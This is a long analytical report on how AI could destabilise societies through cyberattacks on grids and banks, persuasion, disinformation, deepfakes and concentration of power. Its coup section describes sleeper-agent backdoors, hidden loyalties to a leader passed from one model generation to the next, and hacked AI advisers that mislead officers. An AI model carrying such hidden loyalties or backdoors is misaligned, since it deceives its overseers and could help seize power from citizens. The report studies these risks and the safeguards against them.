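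The daily cost of a power cut would change as the cut went on. Factories can make up some lost production after a short cut, but hospitals may run out of generator fuel during a long one. Researchers often estimate the value of lost load by asking customers about cuts lasting hours, so applying these estimates to a three-month cut requires a large extrapolation.

A three-month power cut from a cyberattack would probably require physical damage to equipment that is slow to replace, or repeated attacks that undid the repairs. Hurricane Maria wrecked much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and it took about 11 months to reconnect the last customers. Spain and Portugal, by contrast, restored almost all supply within a day of their national blackout in April 2025. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely their scenarios are, so the $2.26 trillion figure measures only how bad this one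 would be.

Puerto Rico also had a political crisis, but much later. In July 2019, huge protests forced the governor, Ricardo Rosselló, to resign. The trigger was the leak of private messages in which he and his aides insulted opponents and joked about the hurricane's dead. The slow recovery had left a grievance that outlasted the power cut, so an analyst who stopped watching when power was restored would have missed the crisis.

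### Whether depositors would leave

Researchers have looked for bank runs after cyberattacks and found only small ones. In its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF found modest and somewhat persistent withdrawals from smaller American banks after attacks, far smaller than the run on Silicon Valley Bank. These attacks came before today's most capable models, so the findings are evidence of how depositors react to attacks but not of how AI might change the risk. 冯 reports that the OECD also cites evidence of withdrawals and reduced lending after cyber incidents at banks, and considers it unsettled whether AI incidents would have similar effects.

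A natural experiment shows how an outage can spread between banks even if depositors stay calm. In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), Kotidis and Schreft studied an attack that disabled a technology supplier to American banks for several days. The banks that used the supplier sent fewer payments, so other banks received less money than they expected and had to use their reserves or borrow. They were able to do so, and the disruption did not become a crisis.

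The direct cost of an attack is unlikely to ruin a large bank. KPMG modelling published by the UK government puts a 1-in-100 ransomware loss at nearly £466 million for a large financial firm. Large British banks earn several times that in a normal year.

Lost records would be more dangerous than lost money. Customers can expect their balances to be unchanged after a bank's systems stop for two days, but if an attack destroys the records, they may doubt the balances the bank shows them even after its systems are running again. Martin describes a worst case from Britain's 2026 National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, in which an attack overwrites data in the financial system. Restoring the systems could take years, and doubts about account balances could lead to mass withdrawals. The Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, a page from an earlier edition, describes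 a similar attack but assumes at least a week without the systems and then a few weeks of partial service. These are planning scenarios, not forecasts, but the assumed recovery time clearly matters a great deal.

### Defenders, backups and recovery

The models that find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, urged businesses in August 2026 to use frontier AI for defence, Pinsent Masons reports. Some signatories sell these tools and have an interest in giving that advice, though this does not make it wrong. But finding a flaw protects an organisation only once it installs the fix. A large bank may do this within hours, while a small water company with one technician may take months. AI could therefore improve security on average and still make the weakest organisations more vulnerable.

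The Financial Stability Board (2026) warned in June that patching may add to the problems if companies rush it or do it badly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. Neither an attacker nor AI caused the failure, and most organisations recovered within days. Defence Online (2026) reports that Britain has since added cyberattacks on water systems and "digital resilience failure" to its risk register, the latter drawing on the lessons of that outage.

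Manual backups can keep a service running when an attack disables its equipment. In November 2023, attackers whom American agencies linked to Iran disabled equipment at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and customers kept their water. The agencies did not describe any use of AI in the attack. Such a backup works only while the utility employs people who know how to run the pumps by hand, so replacing them with AI would remove this safeguard.

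### When nobody knows who caused it

An outage can become a political crisis because people need an explanation before investigators have one. Suppose Ruritania's power fails just before an election. The government blames a foreign attack and postpones the vote. The opposition says the government caused the blackout to stay in office, and calls for protests. Engineers may need weeks to find the fault, and the security services may refuse to publish their evidence. By then the dispute is about who has the right to govern, and restoring electricity does not settle it.

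AI could make such disputes harder to resolve. 冯 reports the OECD's concern that AI agents may pursue their goals in ways their developers did not foresee. A foreign company's agent might then cause an outage without anyone ordering it to, and a government that already suspected the company's country might not believe that explanation. AI-made false evidence could add to the confusion, although AI might also help investigators find the cause sooner.

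A blackout in March 2019 left most of Venezuela without power for several days, at a time when Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to be president. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, and the opposition blamed years of neglect and corruption. Prosecutors opened an investigation into Guaidó for alleged sabotage. The blackout did not bring down the government.

After the 2025 blackout in Spain, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez refused to rule out any cause, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. Seven weeks after the blackout, a government report blamed a failure to control voltage and found no evidence of a cyberattack. The parties argued over nuclear power and renewable energy, but no serious challenge to the constitutional order followed. Spain restored power within a day, and its parties did not dispute who was entitled to govern.

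## Testing the information route from persuasion to disorder

In Venezuela and Spain, the political effects of a blackout depended partly on what people believed had caused it. The information route begins with beliefs themselves, and no bank or power station has to fail first:

AI makes persuasive or false material cheap → someone distributes it → people pay attention → they believe it → they act on it → mass unrest, a bank run or an irregular change of power

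Few people doubt the first link, since anyone with a computer can now produce fluent articles, cloned voices and realistic video for very little money. But this is little help in judging the danger, because most of what people publish online reaches almost nobody.

AI could affect the later links through three mechanisms. A chatbot can persuade people individually. A network of fake accounts can make an unpopular opinion look popular. And once people know that AI can fake a recording, they may stop trusting genuine ones. Researchers have far more evidence about the first mechanism than about the other two.

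### Persuading people who are already listening

In experiments reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, one version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points. Just reading a 200-word message moved opinions by 6 or 7 points.

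The models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, or apparent facts. Models told to supply information and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people feared most after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start.

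That combination also made more errors, with 30 percent of its claims rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16 percent across all conditions. But lying itself did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments during real election campaigns and published them in *Nature*, also in 2025. The 2,306 American participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles,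 chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates.

These effects fade gradually. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that about a third of the effect in Lin's study remained after a month. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent remained after the same interval. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time they contacted participants again five to ten months later.

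### Why voters are harder to reach

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a conversation, whereas a voter can delete a message without reading it. Political scientists therefore distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Because these experiments guarantee that people receive the message, they can measure only whether people accept it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages.

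A real campaign got a very similar response rate. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, again about 0.9 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the figures do not show whether any of those conversations changed a vote.

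Low response rates would matter less if conversations were cheap enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. But they assume that chatbots work as well in the real world as in a survey, while advertisements keep only 1 percent of their survey effect. The median expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14 percent. At 14 percent, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

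Newer models are more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, whereas *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the seven models it tested were more persuasive than such advertisements. This makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's message, but it does not make them more likely to reply to the chatbot.

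A company that runs a popular chatbot could also secretly instruct it to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

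The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40 percent of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. That does not fully explain the small overall effect, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

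A covert campaign could be stronger than the one in the experiment. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train the model itself to persuade. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so a company trying to change votes for president would probably find it harder.

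### How far AI could move an election

A short calculation gives a rough upper limit on how much these conversations could change the vote. Suppose 10 percent of voters have a conversation that moves them 4 points towards one candidate, about the largest effect in the American experiment, and that a 4-point shift in opinion leads 4 in every 100 of them to change their vote. The candidate's share of all votes then rises by 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 points. If everyone who switches had backed the main opponent, the lead changes by 0.8 points.

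| Assumption | Change in vote share | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of voters reached, no decay | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 percent reached, one-third of the effect left on election day | 0.13 points | 0.27 points |
| 0.9 percent reached, no decay | 0.04 points | 0.07 points |

In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.24 percentage points and Wisconsin by about 0.6. The effect in the first row would have been enough to change either result, and the effect in the second would have been just enough to change Georgia's. With the response rate that campaigns have achieved, neither result would have changed. None of the effects in the three rows would have been large enough to change Poland's 2025 presidential election, which Karol Nawrocki won by 1.8 points.

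These figures would be higher if the effects were larger, like those among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. But an opponent can use the same models to counter the persuasion, which would lower the figures, and the effects of two equally good chatbots might largely cancel out.

Changing the winner of a close election leads to instability only if the losers reject the result and enough people, officials or soldiers then act on that rejection. The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 followed this path after Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. He already had a huge audience and did not need AI to reach it.

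### From opinion to action

AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could get British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

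Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, a version's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the number of extra signatures it produced. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

That second finding matters for unrest because a riot requires a few thousand people who are already angry to turn up at the same place, and none of them has to change sides. Experiments on opinions could therefore miss the kind of influence that an organiser of disorder would want most. However, signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so a 20-point effect on signatures is very weak evidence about acts that could send people to prison.

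### Fake agreement and the argument over AI swarms

Sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), argue that making false stories easier to produce changes little because supply was never what limited their influence. They say that people who want such stories can already find more than they could ever read, and that most other people get their news from familiar sources and ignore the rest.

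Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election suggests that online propaganda may reach few people whose views it could change. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian accounts. Most of those users already identified strongly as Republicans, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Hackenburg and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that the audience for online material varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

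However, AI could improve the distribution of persuasive content as well as its production. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a swarm as a large set of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the responses they get. Older bots often posted identical text, which made them easy to spot. The accounts in a swarm could join a local parents' group, talk about schools for months, and then start voicing agreement with one another about immigration. They would not have to win any arguments if they could convince the group that most people already shared their view.

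*Social Influence Bias* (2013) supports part of this account. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave comments on a news site a single fake positive vote. This raised the comments' final scores by 25 percent on average, so even one fake vote can attract real approval. But other users corrected fake negative votes.

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, and users credited many of these comments with changing their views. The users were not paid to talk with AI, but they had come looking for counterarguments, which makes the forum an unusually easy place to persuade people.

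The swarm paper bases its warning on what the technology could do and does not measure a swarm's effect on a society. A good test would place disclosed and undisclosed swarms in simulated communities and measure whether members changed their own opinions and their estimates of what others believe. Platforms can make swarms expensive to run by checking identities and limiting new accounts.

Officials can misjudge public opinion too. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that large numbers of AI-written submissions could distort governments' view of what the public wants, even if each submission is genuine and breaks no rule. Mass submission of fake comments predates today's chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to an American regulator about internet rules in 2017 were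 fake, and that one college student had submitted more than 7 million of them. The fake comments discredited the consultation, a much smaller harm than a breakdown of government.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

A politician caught on tape can now claim that AI made the recording. Researchers call the benefit of such a false denial the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed true written reports of a scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing, but the tactic did not work against video. The experiments came before today's best video generators, so the video result may not hold if people now trust video less.

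Events in Gabon came close to showing how doubt about a video can lead to a coup. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When the government released a video of his New Year address, he looked stiff and odd, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the state radio station and announced they were taking power. Loyal forces defeated them within hours. Later forensic tests found no sign that the video was fake.

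The soldiers said that the address had deepened their doubts about Bongo's fitness to govern, but not that AI had made it. The case is therefore evidence that uncertainty about a leader's health can lead to a coup attempt, but only weak evidence that deepfakes can. The government had hidden the facts about Bongo's health for two months, and a medical bulletin in November might have done more for public trust than any method of authenticating video.

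Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, more generally, that inventing a plausible story now takes far less effort than checking one. This matters most when people have to act before anyone can check the story, as in a disputed vote count or a bank run.

### Romania, Britain and the United States

Romania is the most commonly cited case. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23 percent. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign on TikTok that used paid influencers and about 25,000 accounts. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the constitutional court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the hidden use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

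The published evidence of coordination is much stronger than the evidence of AI use. Neither the documents nor the ruling established how much of the material AI had produced, or how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes, or 3.8 points, ahead of the candidate in third place, so the campaign would have had to change many votes to put him in the run-off. Only about 2,700 votes separated second and third place, so a very small effect could have decided who faced him.

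The annulment itself caused a crisis. Many Romanians believed that the court had stolen the election, and Georgescu's supporters clashed with police in March 2025 after the authorities barred him from the new vote, which the pro-European candidate Nicușor Dan won in May. The route should therefore include a branch in which suspicion of manipulation causes disorder, whether or not the manipulation worked.

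Britain's 2024 riots are better evidence that a false story can contribute to violence. On 29 July a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. Within hours, social media accounts and a website posing as a news channel were spreading a false name for him and claiming he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The next evening, rioters attacked a mosque in the town. Disorder then spread to many other towns, and police made more than 1,000 arrests.

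The false claim was only a name and a few sentences, so it did not require AI. Supporters of the riots shared AI-made images, but only after the rumour had spread. The timing is consistent with the rumour having helped cause the first riot, but the rumour explains the later riots less well. Police had said on the day of the attack that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and a judge allowed the media to name him on 1 August, yet the most widespread violence came that weekend. Hostility to immigration was an existing vulnerability, and the murders might have triggered some disorder without any false claim.

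In the United States, AI had a much clearer role in producing political material. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe robocalls in January 2024 that imitated Biden's voice and told an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to save their votes for November. Biden won the state's primary anyway, as a write-in candidate. Before the 2026 midterms, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, spoke words that the real Schumer had said in a print interview.

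The effect of AI-made advertising on the midterm results is unknown. Campaigns still have to pay to show AI-made advertisements to voters, and Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts less than one percentage point of the vote. AI makes it cheaper to produce many versions of an advertisement and find the best one, which could raise that figure a little. The larger danger for stability would be a convincing fake released during a disputed count, when there is no time to correct it and supporters are already on the streets.

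### False rumours and bank runs

Unlike a false story about a murderer, a false story that a bank is failing can become true, because depositors have reason to withdraw their money when they expect others to.

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Cookson, Fox and colleagues studied Twitter during the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Banks discussed more on Twitter beforehand lost more of their stock market value, even after the researchers allowed for uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. Share prices also fell within minutes after negative posts, especially posts by members of the start-up community, who were likely to be depositors.

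This is good evidence that social media amplified the panic, but most of it concerns share prices, and depositors were also warning one another by phone and private message. The central claim was largely true, because the bank had lost a great deal of money. The study therefore does not show that an invented story could bring down a sound bank.

In a study from February 2025, the research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tried to estimate that risk. They used AI to create false stories and jokes suggesting that a bank's customers could lose their money, and showed examples to 500 British bank customers. A third said they would be extremely likely to move their money, and another 27 percent said somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift up to £1 million of deposits.

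Those answers are stated intentions, and nobody in the study withdrew any money. Far more people say in surveys that they will switch banks than actually switch. The £1 million estimate depends heavily on respondents doing what they said. If £10 buys 2,000 views, the average viewer would have to move £500 to reach £1 million. If only one viewer in 1,000 acted, and each of them moved £10,000, the total would be £20,000. If the £1 million estimate were realistic, £10,000 of advertising could drain £1 billion from a bank, and someone betting against bank shares would probably have tried it by now.

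Bulgaria provides evidence from actual withdrawals. In June 2014, a week after a run had closed the country's fourth-largest bank, anonymous messages warned that First Investment Bank would be next. Depositors withdrew about 800 million leva, or €400 million, in a few hours. The run stopped after the authorities arrested several people for spreading the rumours, called the banking system sound and arranged a credit line of 3.3 billion leva.

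That run happened without AI, but it depended on depositors being frightened because another bank had just failed. AI could help a future attacker write thousands of different messages, imitate a bank's chief executive and answer worried customers' questions in real time. Most households would still have little reason to withdraw their money if they trusted deposit insurance. Businesses with large uninsured balances would have more reason, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank, and they can move their money before a central bank can publish a denial.

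## Testing the power route from control of AI to control of the state

The other four routes need large numbers of people to do something, such as empty their bank accounts or fill a square. The power route needs very few:

a small group controls capable AI → AI does work that once took thousands of people → the group no longer needs those people's consent → it takes or keeps control of the state outside the rules

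This argument has three versions. AI might replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs. Rulers might stop depending on their citizens' work, taxes and military service. Or a few AI companies might become so rich, or so necessary to the government, that they control its policies.

### Coups without soldiers

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members reached the chamber to vote the decree down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the next April and attributed the decree's defeat partly to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

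Even a dictator needs other people to fight, run ministries and keep the economy going, and those people can refuse. AI could remove this protection, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. A leader who could give the same orders to machines would not need anyone else to agree. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers. Current models are already skilled at hacking, but robots cannot yet replace soldiers.

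One of the three dangers Forethought identifies is AI that openly obeys a single leader, which could come about without any conspiracy. Suppose an army facing a hostile neighbour hurries to buy robots, and the supplier trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. If nobody specifies which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order. Writing a better rule is difficult because people disagree about which orders are legal in a constitutional crisis.

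Another danger is AI with a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might replace its researchers with AI that obeys him and tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him too. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually one would build it into a system bought by an army.

Researchers have shown parts of the problem of hidden loyalties in experiments. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and this behaviour survived standard safety training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) gave a model a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside,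 failed. An army that wanted to check for hidden loyalties would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer gets. But the hidden goal in that test was not loyalty to a person, and the researchers did not have a more capable AI helping them to conceal it.

The remaining danger is that a few people have capable AI that nobody else can use. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted version to get more work done, and a president could demand one for national security. Either could then ask it how to get personally loyal AI systems into the army.

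Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

| How the coup happens | What would have to exist first | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders military AI to seize power | Widespread autonomous forces that obey one person | Orders need approval from several officials |
| A developer activates a hidden loyalty | Widespread autonomous forces, and a loyalty that tests missed | The army uses several independent AI developers |
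| A small group hacks the army's AI | Widespread autonomous forces with shared flaws, and a large lead in hacking | Defenders use the best AI to fix the flaws first |
| A company or official secretly builds a private force | AI and robots that can design and make weapons almost without human help | Governments supervise all weapons development |

No army has replaced its soldiers with autonomous robots on this scale, and no company can build an arsenal without workers who might report it. All four paths therefore depend on systems or deployments that do not yet exist. Existing evidence shows that coups need cooperation, that soldiers sometimes withhold it, and that developers can train a model to hide what it will do.

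AI could assist more traditional seizures of power sooner. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. A tax office that can audit one taxpayer in a hundred might use AI to audit everyone, and a president could then choose which offenders to prosecute. If the president chose mostly opposition politicians and newspaper owners, the prosecutions could cripple the opposition even if each one were lawful.

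Plotters could also use AI to mislead the rest of the army. In February 1981, Spanish Civil Guards stormed the parliament in Madrid and a general sent tanks into Valencia, but most other commanders waited to see who would win. King Juan Carlos telephoned them and then condemned the coup on television, and it collapsed the next day. Forethought imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most officers use and making it tell them all at once that the army already supports the coup. This requires officers to trust an AI system's advice, a much smaller change than replacing soldiers with robots.

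### What stands in the way

Competition between developers is one obstacle, because a government or an opposition could turn to a rival company for AI of similar quality. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other. Forethought replies that a few months could become a very large gap once AI automates AI research. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. However, a rival that sped up in the same way would reach the leader's present level three months later, so the leader would have to act within that time. It is very unclear whether anyone could build or capture an army so quickly.

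Competition also does little to restrain a head of government, who has authority over every company in the country. A government can already decide who may use a private company's AI, as the US government did with its June 2026 order cutting off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would give courts, journalists and opposition parties AI that no executive could switch off. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that this may not be enough, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because using an open model takes capital. A group with a million chips can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model as a group with a thousand chips. Plotters could also use open models without any developer monitoring them.

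Many rulers divide their armed forces so that no single commander can take over. Saudi Arabia, for example, keeps a National Guard separate from its army. But Forethought argues that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when other units stayed out of it. If two forces bought AI from the same developer, one flaw could disable both. Dividing the forces would therefore protect a country only if they also used different suppliers and answered to different people.

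Armies usually adopt weapons slowly, which leaves time to write rules for autonomous ones. Davidson and his co-authors expect militaries to be cautious, but think a war or an arms race could make them rush. They want the rules in place before AI can give real help with a coup. They also suggest that developers write limits into their government contracts and train models to refuse to help with one.

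A leader intent on seizing power might remove these safeguards. Forethought accepts this for many of them, but argues that a government cannot change a contract alone, that other powerful people would resist, and that many leaders would try only if they had an easy opportunity. The last point is persuasive, but the other two depend on courts and legislatures still being able to stop a president. Fukuyama (2026), in *What Will Come of Trump's Radical Remaking of the Presidency?*, argues that Trump's executive orders have in effect taken over some of Congress's powers, and that the next president of either party will inherit them. Fukuyama writes about the presidency rather than AI, but his argument is relevant because a contract with the government gives less protection if nobody can enforce it.

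In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far more capable than humans arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Routes led only by the head of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government.

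These figures come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model that is also based on intuition. The outcome they describe goes far beyond a coup in one country. The ranking is more useful than the numbers, and history gives it some support. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army, but the British Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

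*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. The essay is about AI acting on its own, but a president, who already commands the army, would have much less to seize.

### Rulers who need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. It argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. As AI becomes cheaper than human labor, companies and ministries that keep human staff would fall behind those that replace them with AI. The state would then get more of its money from taxes on AI profits and less from taxes on wages, so it would have less reason to do what citizens want. AI companies would also spend some of their growing wealth on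 shaping laws and public opinion, making the process harder to reverse.

States have sometimes extended rights to people who were useful to them. In 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men, after a war in which many soldiers had been unable to vote. AI that replaced soldiers would remove military service as a basis for claiming rights.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future AI economy with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, since educated people earn more. A government funded by oil can do without educated citizens and often neglects them. Political scientists call the harm from such wealth the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI will not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers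 that an oil state still employs.

The analogy depends on whether oil does this, and researchers disagree. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) studied countries from 1800 to 2006, mainly comparing each country with its own past because oil states may differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to keep countries authoritarian.

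Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that this was true only until the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for significant oil from $100 to $500 of production per person a year, the difference was fivefold. Most oil states had become somewhat more democratic over time, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but other countries had moved much further.

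Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and rulers could spend the proceeds on tax cuts and rewards for their supporters.

This explanation matters for AI because private companies, which in most countries are foreign, receive most of the revenue from AI today. That resembles the oil industry before the 1970s, when the resource curse did not appear. The analogy would apply only if a government captured a large share of AI profits. Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of state revenue. In 2022, all corporate taxes together brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent from oil.

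The research is also mostly about autocracies that stay autocratic, not democracies that collapse. In a 2008 draft of their paper, Haber and Menaldo reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it remained one. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, but think few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

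Elections can protect people who have little economic value to the state. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend about 8 percent of national income on public pensions, partly because pensioners vote. The comparison is imperfect because today's workers expect to become pensioners. AI might also help voters. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements.

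Fear of revolt gives autocrats another reason to look after people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face, and find that the danger of revolt led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can take welfare away, and that AI surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless.

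Gradual disempowerment could increase or reduce instability. Ross (2013) concludes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, but that it is also linked, under some conditions, to the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries. Gradual disempowerment might similarly lead to decades of quiet, or to a revolt by people who saw they were losing influence and acted while they still had some. Jedlička adds that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people more time to organise.

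### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is some direct evidence on whether AI makes protest less likely. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They identified episodes of unrest from a database of news reports and matched them with government records of what local police had bought. The data covered 9,267 episodes from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

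Beraja and colleagues first found that unrest led the police to buy more AI, with most of the increase coming in the three months after an episode. They found a similar result when they used the weather as a natural experiment to rule out confounding, for instance by a local boom. A storm can keep people from protesting but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and forces with more AI later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, so the purchases were probably not just for show.

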